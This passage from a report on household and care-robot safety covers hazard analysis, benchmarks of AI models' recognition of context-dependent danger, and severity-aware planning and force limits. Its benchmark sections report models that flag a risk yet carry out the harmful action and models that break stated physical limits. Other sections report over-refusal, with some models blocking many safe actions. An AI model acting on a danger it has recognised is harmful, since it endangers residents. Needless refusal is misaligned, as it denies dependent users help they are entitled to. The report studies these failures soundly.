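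Under "more", the group imagined a user who forgets that Ari is watching her face, so her consent is no longer informed. Another user might lose the ability to start a video call without the robot. If Ari kept telling a contented woman that she looked lonely, she might begin to doubt her own feelings, which the group called "erosion of confidence". This was one of two hazards missing from BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots. The other was that a robot might change how the user thinks about socialising by offering company only as a cure for low mood.

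The session produced 21 entries. Several, including loss of privacy and lack of informed consent, appear under both functions, so there are closer to a dozen distinct hazards. The five participants also wrote the paper, and they plan to repeat the exercise with a more diverse group. An older person who needs help in the shower might have raised quite different concerns.

EHAZOP also does not estimate how likely or severe each hazard is, so a design team would still have to decide which ones to deal with first. It can also miss hazards because it relies on people's expectations. A care-home resident who is used to people walking in while she is undressed may expect a robot to do the same. The robot would then be doing what she expects, so the guide words might not lead the team to notice her loss of dignity.

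### Why a home is hard to specify

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a company might limit a shuttle to certain streets, daylight, dry weather and speeds below 40 km/h. Outside those conditions, the company does not claim that the shuttle is safe. Hello Robot's guide describes similar conditions for Stretch: flat indoor floors, distance from stairs and an experienced researcher.

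The relevant conditions in a home occur in many combinations. For a feeding arm, they include the tilt of the bed, the height of the table, the light, the type of food and the position of the laptop. Even ten such conditions with three possible values each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Testing each one once, at three meals a day, would take about 54 years.

Engineers don't need to test every combination of conditions if they know which ones matter, but that is hard to know in advance. In the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Ko mentions that a heavy robot might tilt a table, and that people rarely think about lighting when they eat. Roads vary a great deal too, but they have standard signs and lane markings, whereas bedrooms have no comparable standards.

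The people in the home are also part of the domain. A condition such as "the user can press the stop button" may be true at noon and false at night, after she has taken a sleeping tablet. The robot cannot easily detect this change, and it needs a safe state in case conditions change during a task.

One solution is to define the domain separately for each task. A robot might bring a closed bottle from the kitchen to the armchair at any time, but carry hot tea only if the route is clear and no child is in the room. This keeps the robot useful while limiting the more dangerous work to conditions it can check.

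Another is to change the home to suit the robot. Evans used a spoon and a hairbrush with enlarged handles, and the researchers fitted an adapter to his light switch. Ko's carers moved his laptop to make room for the arm. Such changes often work well, but somebody has to maintain them. If the domain requires a clear floor, a person who cannot bend down depends on a carer to keep it clear, and a grandchild who leaves a toy in the hall can put the home outside the domain.

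## Whether AI models recognise danger that depends on context

If nobody can list every dangerous combination in a home beforehand, the robot has to recognise some of them itself. For this, many newer robots rely on AI models trained on large amounts of text and images. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text. It can control a robot by calling ready-made movements such as "pick" and "place". A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns the camera image and the instruction directly into arm movements.

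Both kinds of model accept open-ended instructions, so they can run into dangers that have nothing to do with speed or force. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) gives the example of a robot that accidentally takes someone's medical supplies while collecting rubbish. The robot stays within every contact limit. Such cases fall under *semantic safety*, which concerns what objects, people and situations mean, as well as distance and force. A robot that accepts any spoken order needs much more of it than one that only carries trays, because the designers of a tray-carrying robot can work out most of the dangers in advance.

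### Changing one thing at a time

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with known right answers, can test semantic safety by using pairs of cases that differ in one feature. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts handing a baby a toy with handing the baby a knife. The arm movement is much the same, so a model that hands over the toy but refuses to hand over the knife has probably responded to the difference in meaning. Without the toy test, a clumsy model that drops the knife would look as cautious as one that refuses to pick it up.

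Chen and colleagues trained a VLA called π0 only on safe tasks and then ran it on a real robot arm, using a soft mannequin as the baby. The model completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones. After they added examples of refusals to its training, it completed 83% of the safe handovers and none of the dangerous ones. In simulation, however, most of the failures that remained after this training were in pairs like this one, where the safe and dangerous versions look alike.

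### Single actions and long tasks

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that varies the properties of objects. For example, wiping a stove burner with a cloth is safe if the burner is cold and hazardous if it is hot. The benchmark has 41 such causes of hazards in five categories: fire, electricity, hygiene, damage to objects, and injury. The models read a written description of each scene, so the test does not depend on their ability to interpret images.

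One part of the benchmark contains 1,000 single actions, half of them safe, and the model labels each as safe or unsafe. The other part contains 243 long tasks, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast, which take about 22 steps on average. The scenes for these tasks have an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. About five of the hazards can arise during the task, such as a metal spoon left in the microwave, and about seven afterwards, such as a stove left on. The model writes a complete plan, a text-based simulator runs it, and the plan counts as unsafe if even one hazard occurs.

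| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Safe actions accepted | Unsafe actions flagged | Long tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 84.0% | 97.4% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.2% | 77.3% | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 78.6% | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 88.6% | 72.2% | 29.2% |
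| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.4% | 69.4% | 81.4% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.3% | 73.2% | 63.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% | 59.6% | 69.6% | 19.8% |

The last column gives each model's best result from five kinds of prompt, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro safely completed 35.8% of the long tasks without any help, and 78.2% when the prompt included examples of safe plans and general safety guidelines, then asked the model to check its own plan. The self-check raised GPT-5-mini's share of plans without hazards from 61% to 70%, but the model finished so many fewer tasks that its rate of safe completion fell from 53% to 48%.

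Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise an unsafe action in isolation but struggle to stay safe over a long sequence. Simple arithmetic explains part of the drop. Qwen3-32B flagged 91.8% of unsafe single actions. If it handled each of 12 hazards correctly at that rate, it would get through all of them in

0.918¹² ≈ 36%

of tasks. In fact, its plans were free of hazards in 28% of tasks without help and 51% with the best prompt. The calculation is crude, since a plan may never touch some of the hazards, but it suggests that Qwen3-32B's long plans are about as safe as its single judgements would predict. To avoid all 12 hazards in 95% of tasks, a model would have to handle each one correctly 99.6% of the time.

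The newest of the nine models, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, so current models may well do better.

### A severity score without a person

CAPSafe also grades how bad each hazard is. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, independently scored each of the 41 hazard causes from 1 to 10. Farag and colleagues averaged the two scores and sorted the causes into four levels: low, moderate, high and severe. The two models ranked the causes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. Three human judges compared 30 pairs of hazards, and in 28 pairs the majority agreed with the models about which hazard was worse.

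The scores are therefore consistent, but each one is assigned to a hazard cause, so it can't vary with who lives in the house. Liquid soap on the floor is always "moderate", the same level as serving expired food. That may be fair for a healthy adult, but it seems too low for the 84-year-old woman in the earlier spill example. An open drawer is always "low", even though a blind resident could walk into it.

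The scenes can include objects such as a teddy bear or a basketball, but they contain no people who could slip on the soap. Even a model capable of taking the resident into account would therefore have no opportunity to do so. Plain water on the floor is not one of the 41 causes.

Only four of the causes are in the injury category: a sharp object on the floor or a seat, a bar of soap on the floor, liquid soap on the floor, and a door or drawer left open. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model overall on single actions, flagged only 65% of the unsafe actions in this category. All nine models' scores for injury are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the category had about 20 examples.

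The models also did not become steadily more careful as severity rose. They caught most of the "severe" hazards but did worse on "high" ones, such as switching on a microwave with a sponge inside.

### Finding the danger in a picture or a video

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the picture fixed and changes the instruction. One picture shows a candle, a lighter, a coffee table and curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. The benchmark has 1,512 such pairs of instructions, and a model passes a pair only if it judges both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

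The 13 models in the main comparison, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, averaged 24.1%. They approved both instructions in most pairs rather than guessing at random, approving 88% of the safe instructions and catching only 30% of the dangerous ones. Lu and colleagues used another AI model to check the explanations and found that nearly four in five missed hazards came with an explanation that left out the crucial detail, such as the curtains. Results were better on a small set of 50 real photographs, where all 16 models tested averaged 49%.

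In CAPSafe, the leading models had the opposite problem and rejected many safe actions, probably because CAPSafe states in writing that the burner is hot or the plate is dirty, and its prompt lists the kinds of hazard to consider. In GuardianBench, the model has to notice the curtains and connect them to the flame. A robot at home also has to find hazards without being told about them, which is harder.

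GuardianBench's severity scale also assumes an able-bodied resident. Experts scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, and Lu and colleagues discarded any hazardous instruction if the two scores multiplied to less than 9. The scale lists a small spill as an example of severity 2, a "minor nuisance". A spill that is likely but not certain would therefore score 2 × 4 = 8 and be discarded. If someone in the home could break a hip on the wet floor, the severity would be 4, and even a possible accident would score 4 × 3 = 12 and be kept. Lu and colleagues also excluded photographs with people in them from the real-photo set.

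*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model warns of danger at the right moment. It uses 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a physics simulator and the rest from a video generator. A warning earns full marks if it comes after the robot has visibly started towards the danger and at least 0.2 seconds before harm becomes very likely.

| Model | Warned in time | Warned too early | Missed the danger |
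|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15% | 67% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 22% | 54% | 9% |

The remaining warnings came late. A warning counted as "too early" if the robot had not yet done anything dangerous, so the model might have raised the same alarm in a safe video. The benchmark contains no safe videos that could test this. Its severity grades depend on the medical care a victim would need, or on the cost of repairs if only property is at risk. These grades could in principle be higher for a frail victim, but the benchmark does not pair the same accident with two different people.

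### When safety conflicts with another value

A robot that recognises a danger may still have to decide what matters most. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a hallway with water on the floor and a woman crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can either mop up or comfort her first. Its benchmark pairs each of 8,707 AI-generated household images with several reasonable actions that serve different values, such as safety, privacy or efficiency.

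The ten vision-language models in the study tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the prompt told a model to put a different value first, it chose a matching action in 13% to 25% of cases, about as often as random choice would (20%). A robot might therefore stay in the bathroom in case a woman falls, even after she tells it that privacy comes first. Most of these models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. Training on the benchmark raised one model's score in these cases from 18% to 78%, so the weakness seems fixable.

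### From judging a danger to acting on it

Models do best when they only have to read about a danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark ASIMOV-2.0, which was tested on models from around September 2025. Its text part has 319 scenarios based on reports from US emergency departments, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options in 92.3% of cases.

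The benchmark then adds an action, such as telling the grandmother, that can remove, reduce or increase the risk, or leave it unchanged. The best model judged this effect correctly in 74% of cases, and the severity of the remaining risk in 66%. All model families recognised risks less well in generated videos than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 varies the objects in a picture and the robot's physical limits. A model might be told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kg, and then have to point to objects the robot can safely pick up. Models broke the stated limit in 39% to 75% of cases.

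In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models that were current in November 2026. They built 91 hazardous scenes for a simulated robot arm, many with an ordinary instruction such as "close the microwave" while a cat sits in the way of the door. Each model first answered whether carrying out the instruction would be risky, then controlled the arm in a separate run with the same scene and instruction. These tasks cannot be completed safely, so the right response is to refuse.

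| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when controlling the arm | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |

In the remaining runs, the model failed at the task without causing harm. The figures for risk judgement somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

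Even so, the gap between judging danger and acting safely is large. In about half of the harmful runs across all 12 VLMs, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In two-thirds of its harmful runs, Claude Fable 5.2 instead noticed a danger and went ahead anyway. For example, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guarded against a collision when the danger was poisoning.

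Poisoning was the hardest category for the VLMs as a group. They refused only 7% of these instructions and caused harm in 61% of the runs. The task was usually to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten, which hurts nobody at that moment. Language models made a similar mistake when they approved moving people's mobility aids into a corner.

Chang and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to low, and the models might do better at a higher setting. However, asking them to write down their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the rate of harm from 37% to 30%.

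### Missed danger and needless refusal

Since models judge risk better than they act on it, a robot could put the question "is this risky?" to a model before every movement. How well this works depends on how often the model objects to safe actions. Half of CAPSafe's single actions are unsafe, but in a real home the share is surely much lower. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous and the models perform as they did in the benchmark:

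| Model | Dangerous actions caught (of 10) | Safe actions blocked (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.9 | 225 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.2 | 65 |

Gemini 3 Pro blocks about 160 more safe actions than Qwen3-32B and catches 0.7 more dangerous ones, or roughly one extra danger caught for every 215 needless refusals. Those refusals may be worth it if the danger is a fire in the home of a man who cannot leave his bed, but not if it is liquid soap on a healthy adult's floor, because that person would soon switch the check off.

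But needless refusals also harm this man more, because he depends on the robot. Gemini 3 Pro would refuse two or three of every ten safe requests, so making the robot more cautious does not clearly help him. He needs a model that makes fewer errors of both kinds.

A robot can often make a task safe instead of refusing it. In CAPSafe, for example, a model can plan to wash a dirty plate or use a clean one. Models missed many of these chances, and even after checking their own plans, they left 57% of the hazards they encountered unresolved. A robot could also ask the person, but a model gets no credit for a good question on a benchmark that accepts only "safe" or "unsafe".

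### A test that changes only the person

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, lists safe interaction with vulnerable users among the challenges for household robots. But a search of recent preprints found no benchmark that changes only the person and keeps the scene and the action the same, though one may exist elsewhere.

A test of whether a model takes the person into account needs an action that is acceptable for one person and not for another. Two of the benchmarks come close to this. HazardArena can make a handover dangerous by changing who receives the object, but this also changes the wording of the instruction. Chang and colleagues combined their hazards with four victims (a human hand, a baby, a kitten and a puppy). The rate of harm hardly varied, from 32% to 39%, but putting a knife on any of these victims is wrong.

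Suppose two descriptions of a scene are identical except that one says a woman is sighted and the other says she is blind. In both, she is sitting on her sofa listening to the radio when a robot brings her a full glass of water. It plans to put the glass on the floor beside her right foot and leave without speaking. The sighted woman can see the glass and step around it, but the blind woman may kick it over when she stands up and then walk through the water.

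This pair alone could not tell understanding from a reflex, because a model that objects whenever it reads the word "blind" would pass. The test therefore also needs a safe place for the glass:

| Where the robot puts the glass | Sighted woman | Blind woman |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor by her foot, without telling her | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| On the side table where she always keeps her drink | Acceptable | Acceptable |

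The model with the reflex gets three of the four cases right. In the fourth, it needlessly refuses a blind woman a drink in her usual place, a mistake that affects only disabled people.

Several people, including blind people and occupational therapists, should decide the right answers, and the designers should drop any case on which this group disagrees. Some members may think, for example, that a glass on the floor is a bad idea for anybody. With 200 such sets, the margin of error on a model's score would be at most about 7 percentage points.

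A version of the test with pictures is harder to build, because blindness is often invisible. A white cane would show that the resident is blind, but it would also add a tripping hazard to the scene. A cleaner test would keep the picture identical and give the model a short written profile of the resident, as a family might when setting up a robot. The model should then control a simulated arm, so that the test measures where the glass ends up as well as what the model says.

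Blindness mainly makes the accident more likely. To test whether a model also adjusts severity, the profile could say instead that the woman has osteoporosis. Osteoporosis doesn't affect her sight, so it shouldn't change the model's estimate of how likely she is to knock the glass over, but it should raise the estimate of how badly a fall would injure her.

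## How a robot can take severity into account when it plans and moves

A robot that recognises a danger still has to turn that judgement into a route, a speed and a grip. A motion planner does this by giving each possible movement a penalty and choosing the movement with the lowest. Traditional planners base the penalty on time and distance and simply rule out collisions. Some newer ones add a penalty for the harm a mistake could do, which can include a number for the person's frailty.

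### Planning for failures that will happen

*Failing Gracefully* assumes that household robots will sometimes drop things or lose power, however well engineers build them. For each moment on a route, its method therefore estimates what would happen if the robot failed then, without considering how likely a failure is.

The *interaction probability*, P, is the chance that one part of the robot, its load or the load's contents would harm a particular person or object after a failure. The *severity factor*, S, is a number for how bad that harm would be. The best route is the one with the lowest total of

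V + w × (sum of P × S)

added up over every moment of the journey.

- V is the cost of the movement itself, such as time or distance.
- The sum covers every pairing of a hazard on the robot with a person or object nearby.
- w is the weight that harm gets against efficiency.

Each pairing of object and person has its own S, so hot coffee near a frail woman can have a higher S than the same coffee near a technician.

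The researchers estimate P from geometry. They draw a box around the load and another around each object below it, then calculate what fraction of the smaller box overlaps the other when viewed from above. An object with no overlap gets a probability of zero. This method suits a falling block better than a falling mug, which can splash someone sitting to the side.

In the experiment, a simulated arm carried a block across a table along four paths. The researchers gave red objects on the table a severity of 10 and white ones a severity of 2, and set w to 1. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance per run that the arm would drop the block.

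| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one, but it gave the lowest total cost to path 2, which did 14 times as much harm in simulation as path 3. The total costs of these two paths differed by 0.012, and a weight of 1.2 instead of 1 would have been just enough to give path 3 the lowest. Each path had only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky ones could explain part of the difference in harm. The study also scored ready-made paths and left a planner that searches for its own route to future work.

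### Hot coffee past an armchair

Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee through a living room where someone is sitting in an armchair. The short route has a 0.02 chance of spilling the coffee on that person. A detour adds 10 units of time but avoids that risk. In the same units, a scald has a severity of 100 for a healthy adult and 1,000 for a frail one.

| Route | Healthy adult | Frail adult |
|---|---|---|
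| Short | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 |

The robot should take the short route past the healthy adult and the detour around the frail one. The detour becomes the better choice when severity exceeds 10 / 0.02 = 500. An error in the severity value changes the robot's route only if it moves the value across this threshold.

The robot often will not know who is in the chair. If the chance that the person is frail is q, the expected severity is 1,000q + 100(1 − q), which exceeds 500 when q is greater than 4/9, or about 44%. A worst-case rule assumes a severity of 1,000 for everyone and always takes the detour.

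The threshold is close to a half because the two mistakes are about equally bad. Taking the short route past a frail person is 10 units worse than making the detour, and making the detour around a healthy person is 8 units worse than taking the short route. If a scald to the frail person had a severity of 10,000, the expected severity would pass 500 at a 4% chance of frailty. The two rules therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour for very severe harms.

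Measuring severity in time also makes it easier to see whether a number is sensible. If one unit is a second, a severity of 500 means that preventing a scald is worth a delay of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Hardly anyone would accept a scald to save eight minutes, so real severity numbers need to be much higher. Real spills should also be much rarer. If the chance of a spill is 1 in 100,000 per trip, a ten-second detour to avoid it is justified if preventing a scald is worth at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

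Fitting a lid may be easier than finding out who is in the chair. If the lid cut the chance of a spill from 0.02 to 0.002, the short route's penalty would fall to 0.2 for the healthy adult and 2 for the frail one, making it the better route in both cases.

### Severity numbers from AI models

A home contains too many combinations of objects for anyone to enter every severity number by hand. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) get these numbers from an AI model. For each pair of carried and nearby objects, the model gives six scores between 0 and 1, one for each direction, because water above a laptop is more dangerous than water beside it. The planner also accounts for barriers, so a shelf over the laptop lowers the risk of carrying water above the shelf.

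A formula then converts each score, u, into a cost before the planner adjusts it for distance:

50u + (1,000,000 − 50) × u²⁰⁰

A score of 0.5 gives a cost of 25, 0.95 gives 83, and 0.99 gives about 134,000. This steep rise makes the robot treat the worst combinations as almost forbidden. But if the model gives a score of 0.95 when the right score is 0.99, the cost is about 1,600 times too low.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulated kitchens with a laptop, fragile objects and a hot stove, but no people. If the system labelled everyone as "person", it would apply the same scores to a toddler and a technician.

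*CaSCo* (Kumar, Liu and Sung, 2026) lets a robot push harmless objects out of its way. A language or vision-language model gives each movable object a risk number, and a physics simulator predicts which objects each push would move. The planner looks for the path that minimizes the total risk of the objects disturbed. Pushing a cardboard box into empty space adds only the box's number to the total, while pushing it into a wine glass adds the glass's number as well.

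Each object counts only once, however far it moves, so the penalty for moving a walking frame would be the same whether the robot nudged it by 5 cm or pushed it out of its owner's reach. The penalty might also be too low, because a metal frame is hard to break. To set it correctly, the model would have to account for somebody in the house being unable to walk without the frame.

### Control barrier functions

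A planner that only adds up costs will accept some risk to a person if it saves enough time. A *control barrier function* instead keeps the robot inside a set of allowed states. It is a formula, h, that is zero or positive in every allowed state and negative in every forbidden one. For a minimum distance from a person,

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

The controller accepts only movements that keep the rate of change of h at or above −γh, where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With a minimum distance of 10 cm and γ = 2 per second:

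| Distance to the person | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0 |

If the person leans forward at 0.5 m/s when the robot is 20 cm away, the robot must back away at 0.3 m/s. The controller otherwise changes the planned movement as little as possible. The guarantee holds only if the robot has the person's correct position and can move as fast as the formula requires.

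Severity does not appear in the formula, so a designer has to build it into the limit, for example with a larger minimum distance when the robot holds a knife or the person has brittle bones. A minimum distance works only for tasks that don't require contact, so a robot that feeds a frail person can't keep one.

For many dangers, such a formula is also hard to write at all. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) mentions a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, or hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The positions and speeds could be the same with a person who can eat both foods safely. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such rules in advance.

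### Caregiving constraints from the scene

A robot can work out the rules for each situation. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes E²-CARE, a system that does this for caregiving. It uses camera images to build a three-dimensional map of the objects, the people and the robot, including the tool in its gripper. A language model then selects what matters for the task and writes constraints, such as keeping the arm out of the line between a person and the television. Control barrier functions apply these constraints while the arm moves.

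The robot must always satisfy hard constraints, such as a minimum distance from people, but it can break soft constraints, such as not blocking the view of the television, if it cannot satisfy everything at once.

Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and patient hoists. Given a perfect map of the scene, the system identified 89% to 95% of the constraints that human annotators listed, depending on the task. The table shows how much of the time one robot arm satisfied every constraint.

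| Task | E²-CARE | Fixed limits only | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, person watching television | 96% | 42% | 35% |
| Feeding at a shared table | 90% | 42% | 36% |
| Cooking near the person | 92% | 69% | 46% |
| Cooking with a carer present | 83% | 46% | 31% |
| Bathing in a bathtub chair | 75% | 55% | 34% |
| Bathing in bed | 66% | 44% | 42% |
| Combing hair, person watching television | 87% | 60% | 38% |
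| Combing hair, person talking to a carer | 85% | 47% | 33% |

A rival system that also used a language model but kept only a plain list of objects scored 43% to 72%. It often invented constraints and then stopped because it could not satisfy them. E²-CARE completed the task without a collision in about 95% of runs in one comparison and 87% in another with the same arm. With two smaller arms, its rate was about 75%.

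The weakest result was for bathing in bed, where the person may be least able to move away. Even with perfect information about the scene, the arm satisfied every constraint only 74% of the time. The measure doesn't show how dangerous the violations were, because it counts a blocked view of the television the same as a blade near someone's face.

The system also uses little information about the person. In Wu and colleagues' knife example, the minimum distance is 10 cm for everybody. A user can state preferences in words, but these shape the soft constraints, which the robot can violate. The language model writes constraints only once per skill, so if a grandchild walks in while the robot is slicing bread, the robot keeps its distance but can't apply any special rules for children until its next skill.

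Wu and colleagues also tried two real robot arms with groups of five volunteers, who felt safer when the constraints were on. The volunteers were 20 to 26 years old, so we can infer little from their ratings about how an older person who needs care would feel.

### Force limits for a particular person

For tasks that involve contact, the limit can apply to force. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define a safety margin:

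margin = 1 − F / F_max

F is the contact force, and F_max is the highest force allowed in that context. A positive margin means the contact is within the limit. Suppose a feeding arm presses against a cheek with 40 N. Under ISO's limit of 65 N for the face, the margin is 0.38. If a doctor had set a limit of 30 N for a woman with fragile bones, the same push would have a margin of −0.33.

The right F_max is hard to find because today's measured contact limits come mostly from healthy adults. Pagliarani and colleagues stress that contact near a premature baby's head or airway requires evidence specific to such babies. If the limit is too high, the robot can injure someone even when it calculates a comfortable margin.

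The robot also cannot predict a contact force exactly. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore propose that it use a cautious estimate of its margin, set so that the true margin should fall below it in at most a chosen share of trials. If this estimate is positive, the robot may act. Otherwise it switches to a fallback, such as slowing down or asking for help.

Designers could choose the share of contacts allowed to exceed the limit according to severity. One in 20 may be acceptable if the worst result is a red mark, but far too many if it is a broken rib. Allowing a smaller share requires much more testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one contact in 1,000 exceeds the limit, a team would need about 3,000 trials with no violations.

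### Models that warn the robot

A separate AI model can check a plan before the robot carries it out. The model in Lu, Zhou and colleagues' *HomeGuard* (2026) takes a photograph and an instruction, such as "heat food in the microwave". It first marks the object the robot will handle and any nearby objects that could make the task dangerous. Then it classifies the instruction as safe or unsafe and explains the hazard. Its training data include pairs of photographs that differ in one detail, such as a metal bowl in the microwave instead of a ceramic one.

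Lu and colleagues tested it on 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones:

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Right hazard named | Safe scenes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard, larger version | 91% | 75% | 13% |
| The same model before this training | 68% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 61% | 25% |

HomeGuard's warnings also helped another model plan household tasks in simulation. The share of tasks the model completed safely rose from 30% to 46%, so more than half still failed or involved a hazard. In one demonstration, HomeGuard marked a laptop as a danger, and the robot's plan included moving the laptop away before pouring a drink.

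The training is based on 33 safety principles. Several mention children, but none mentions frail or disabled adults. The principles are also not ranked by importance. One covers mixing bleach with ammonia, which can produce deadly fumes, and another covers keeping many potted plants in a bedroom at night, which is hardly dangerous.

The smaller models in Choi, Kwon and colleagues' *EMBGUARD* (2026) take a picture and a single proposed action, and output whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk it involves, and what causes the danger. On 329 real photographs, the better version classified 54% of the actions correctly, barely above chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 58% correctly, but it labeled 83% of the harmless actions as risky. Four people who judged a sample of the photographs were right 86% of the time.

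A warning with the wrong explanation can lead to the wrong remedy. Choi and colleagues gave warnings to other models and compared the precautions those models chose with ones people recommended. The choices matched 90% of the time when both the type of risk and its cause were correct, 79% when only the type was wrong, 59% when only the cause was wrong, and 28% when both were wrong. For example, one warning described a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping risk instead of an electrical one, which led to a generic precaution that didn't address the electrical hazard.

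Both HomeGuard and EMBGuard give a yes-or-no verdict, which makes it hard to adjust for severity. In the coffee example, a ten-unit detour becomes worthwhile when the chance of a scald reaches 10% if the severity is 100, or 1% if the severity is 1,000. A robot that receives only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot apply both thresholds. A warning model would be more useful if it gave a probability and the severity were set separately for each household.

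### Duties that outlast the task

Suppose a robot spills water in the hall while bringing a woman a drink, and she then asks it to find her glasses. If it treats each request separately, it may leave the puddle behind. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot's safety duty should continue from one task to the next until the robot has made the surroundings safe.

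In the earlier spill calculation, the chance that someone steps in the water was 0.5 at home and 0.05 in the laboratory, where a colleague soon mops it up. A robot that cleaned up as reliably as that colleague would reduce the woman's chance of a serious injury from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, even if it had no information about her bones or balance.

The robot needs to know whether the floor is dry. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. A "cleaned" note in its memory does not prove that the cloth is clean, so the robot should check the cloth before wiping a light-coloured chair with it. Likewise, it should check the hall floor again before dropping the task of cleaning it.

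A robot may also have to give up on a task without creating a new danger, which Tsai and colleagues call *safe non-completion*. If it cannot deliver a hot drink, it should put the cup down somewhere stable. It also has to plan how it stops. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water's surface by 22 degrees and spilled some. With a controller that accounted for the water's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the surface tilted only 5 degrees. A robot slowing evenly from 1 m/s would travel about 7 cm farther during the gentler stop, so it would have to notice a person slightly earlier.

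Tsai and colleagues also want robots to keep safety rules separate from ordinary requests, and to record who may change each rule. A guest could then ask the robot to fetch a cup, but could not cancel a speed limit that the family had set for a frail grandmother.

The proposal includes no experiments and does not rank duties by severity. A robot that had to choose between guarding a puddle and answering a call from the bedroom would still need some measure of how bad each outcome could be.

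### When the numbers are wrong

These methods differ in what they need to know about the person, and in how they fail if that information is wrong.

| Method | Information about the person | Source of the severity numbers or limits | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failing Gracefully* | Position and vulnerability | Researchers, by hand | The robot carries a hazard too close, or makes needless detours |
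| Lee and colleagues | At most a label such as "person" | An AI model | A small error near the top of the scale changes the cost enormously |
| Kumar and colleagues | Which objects the person relies on | An AI model | The robot pushes away something the person needs |
| Wu and colleagues | Position and stated preferences | Fixed limits, plus constraints from a language model | The controller does not enforce a missing constraint |
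| Pagliarani and colleagues | How much force each body part can take | Injury research | A harmful contact appears to be within the limit |
| HomeGuard and EMBGuard | Whatever the picture shows | None, only a yes-or-no verdict | A missed danger, a false alarm or the wrong remedy |
| Tsai and colleagues | Which protections apply, and who may change them | The people who set the protections | A duty lapses too early, or blocks the robot for too long |

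A family or an occupational therapist could supply much of the missing information when they set up the robot. They would have to update it after an operation or a change of medicine.

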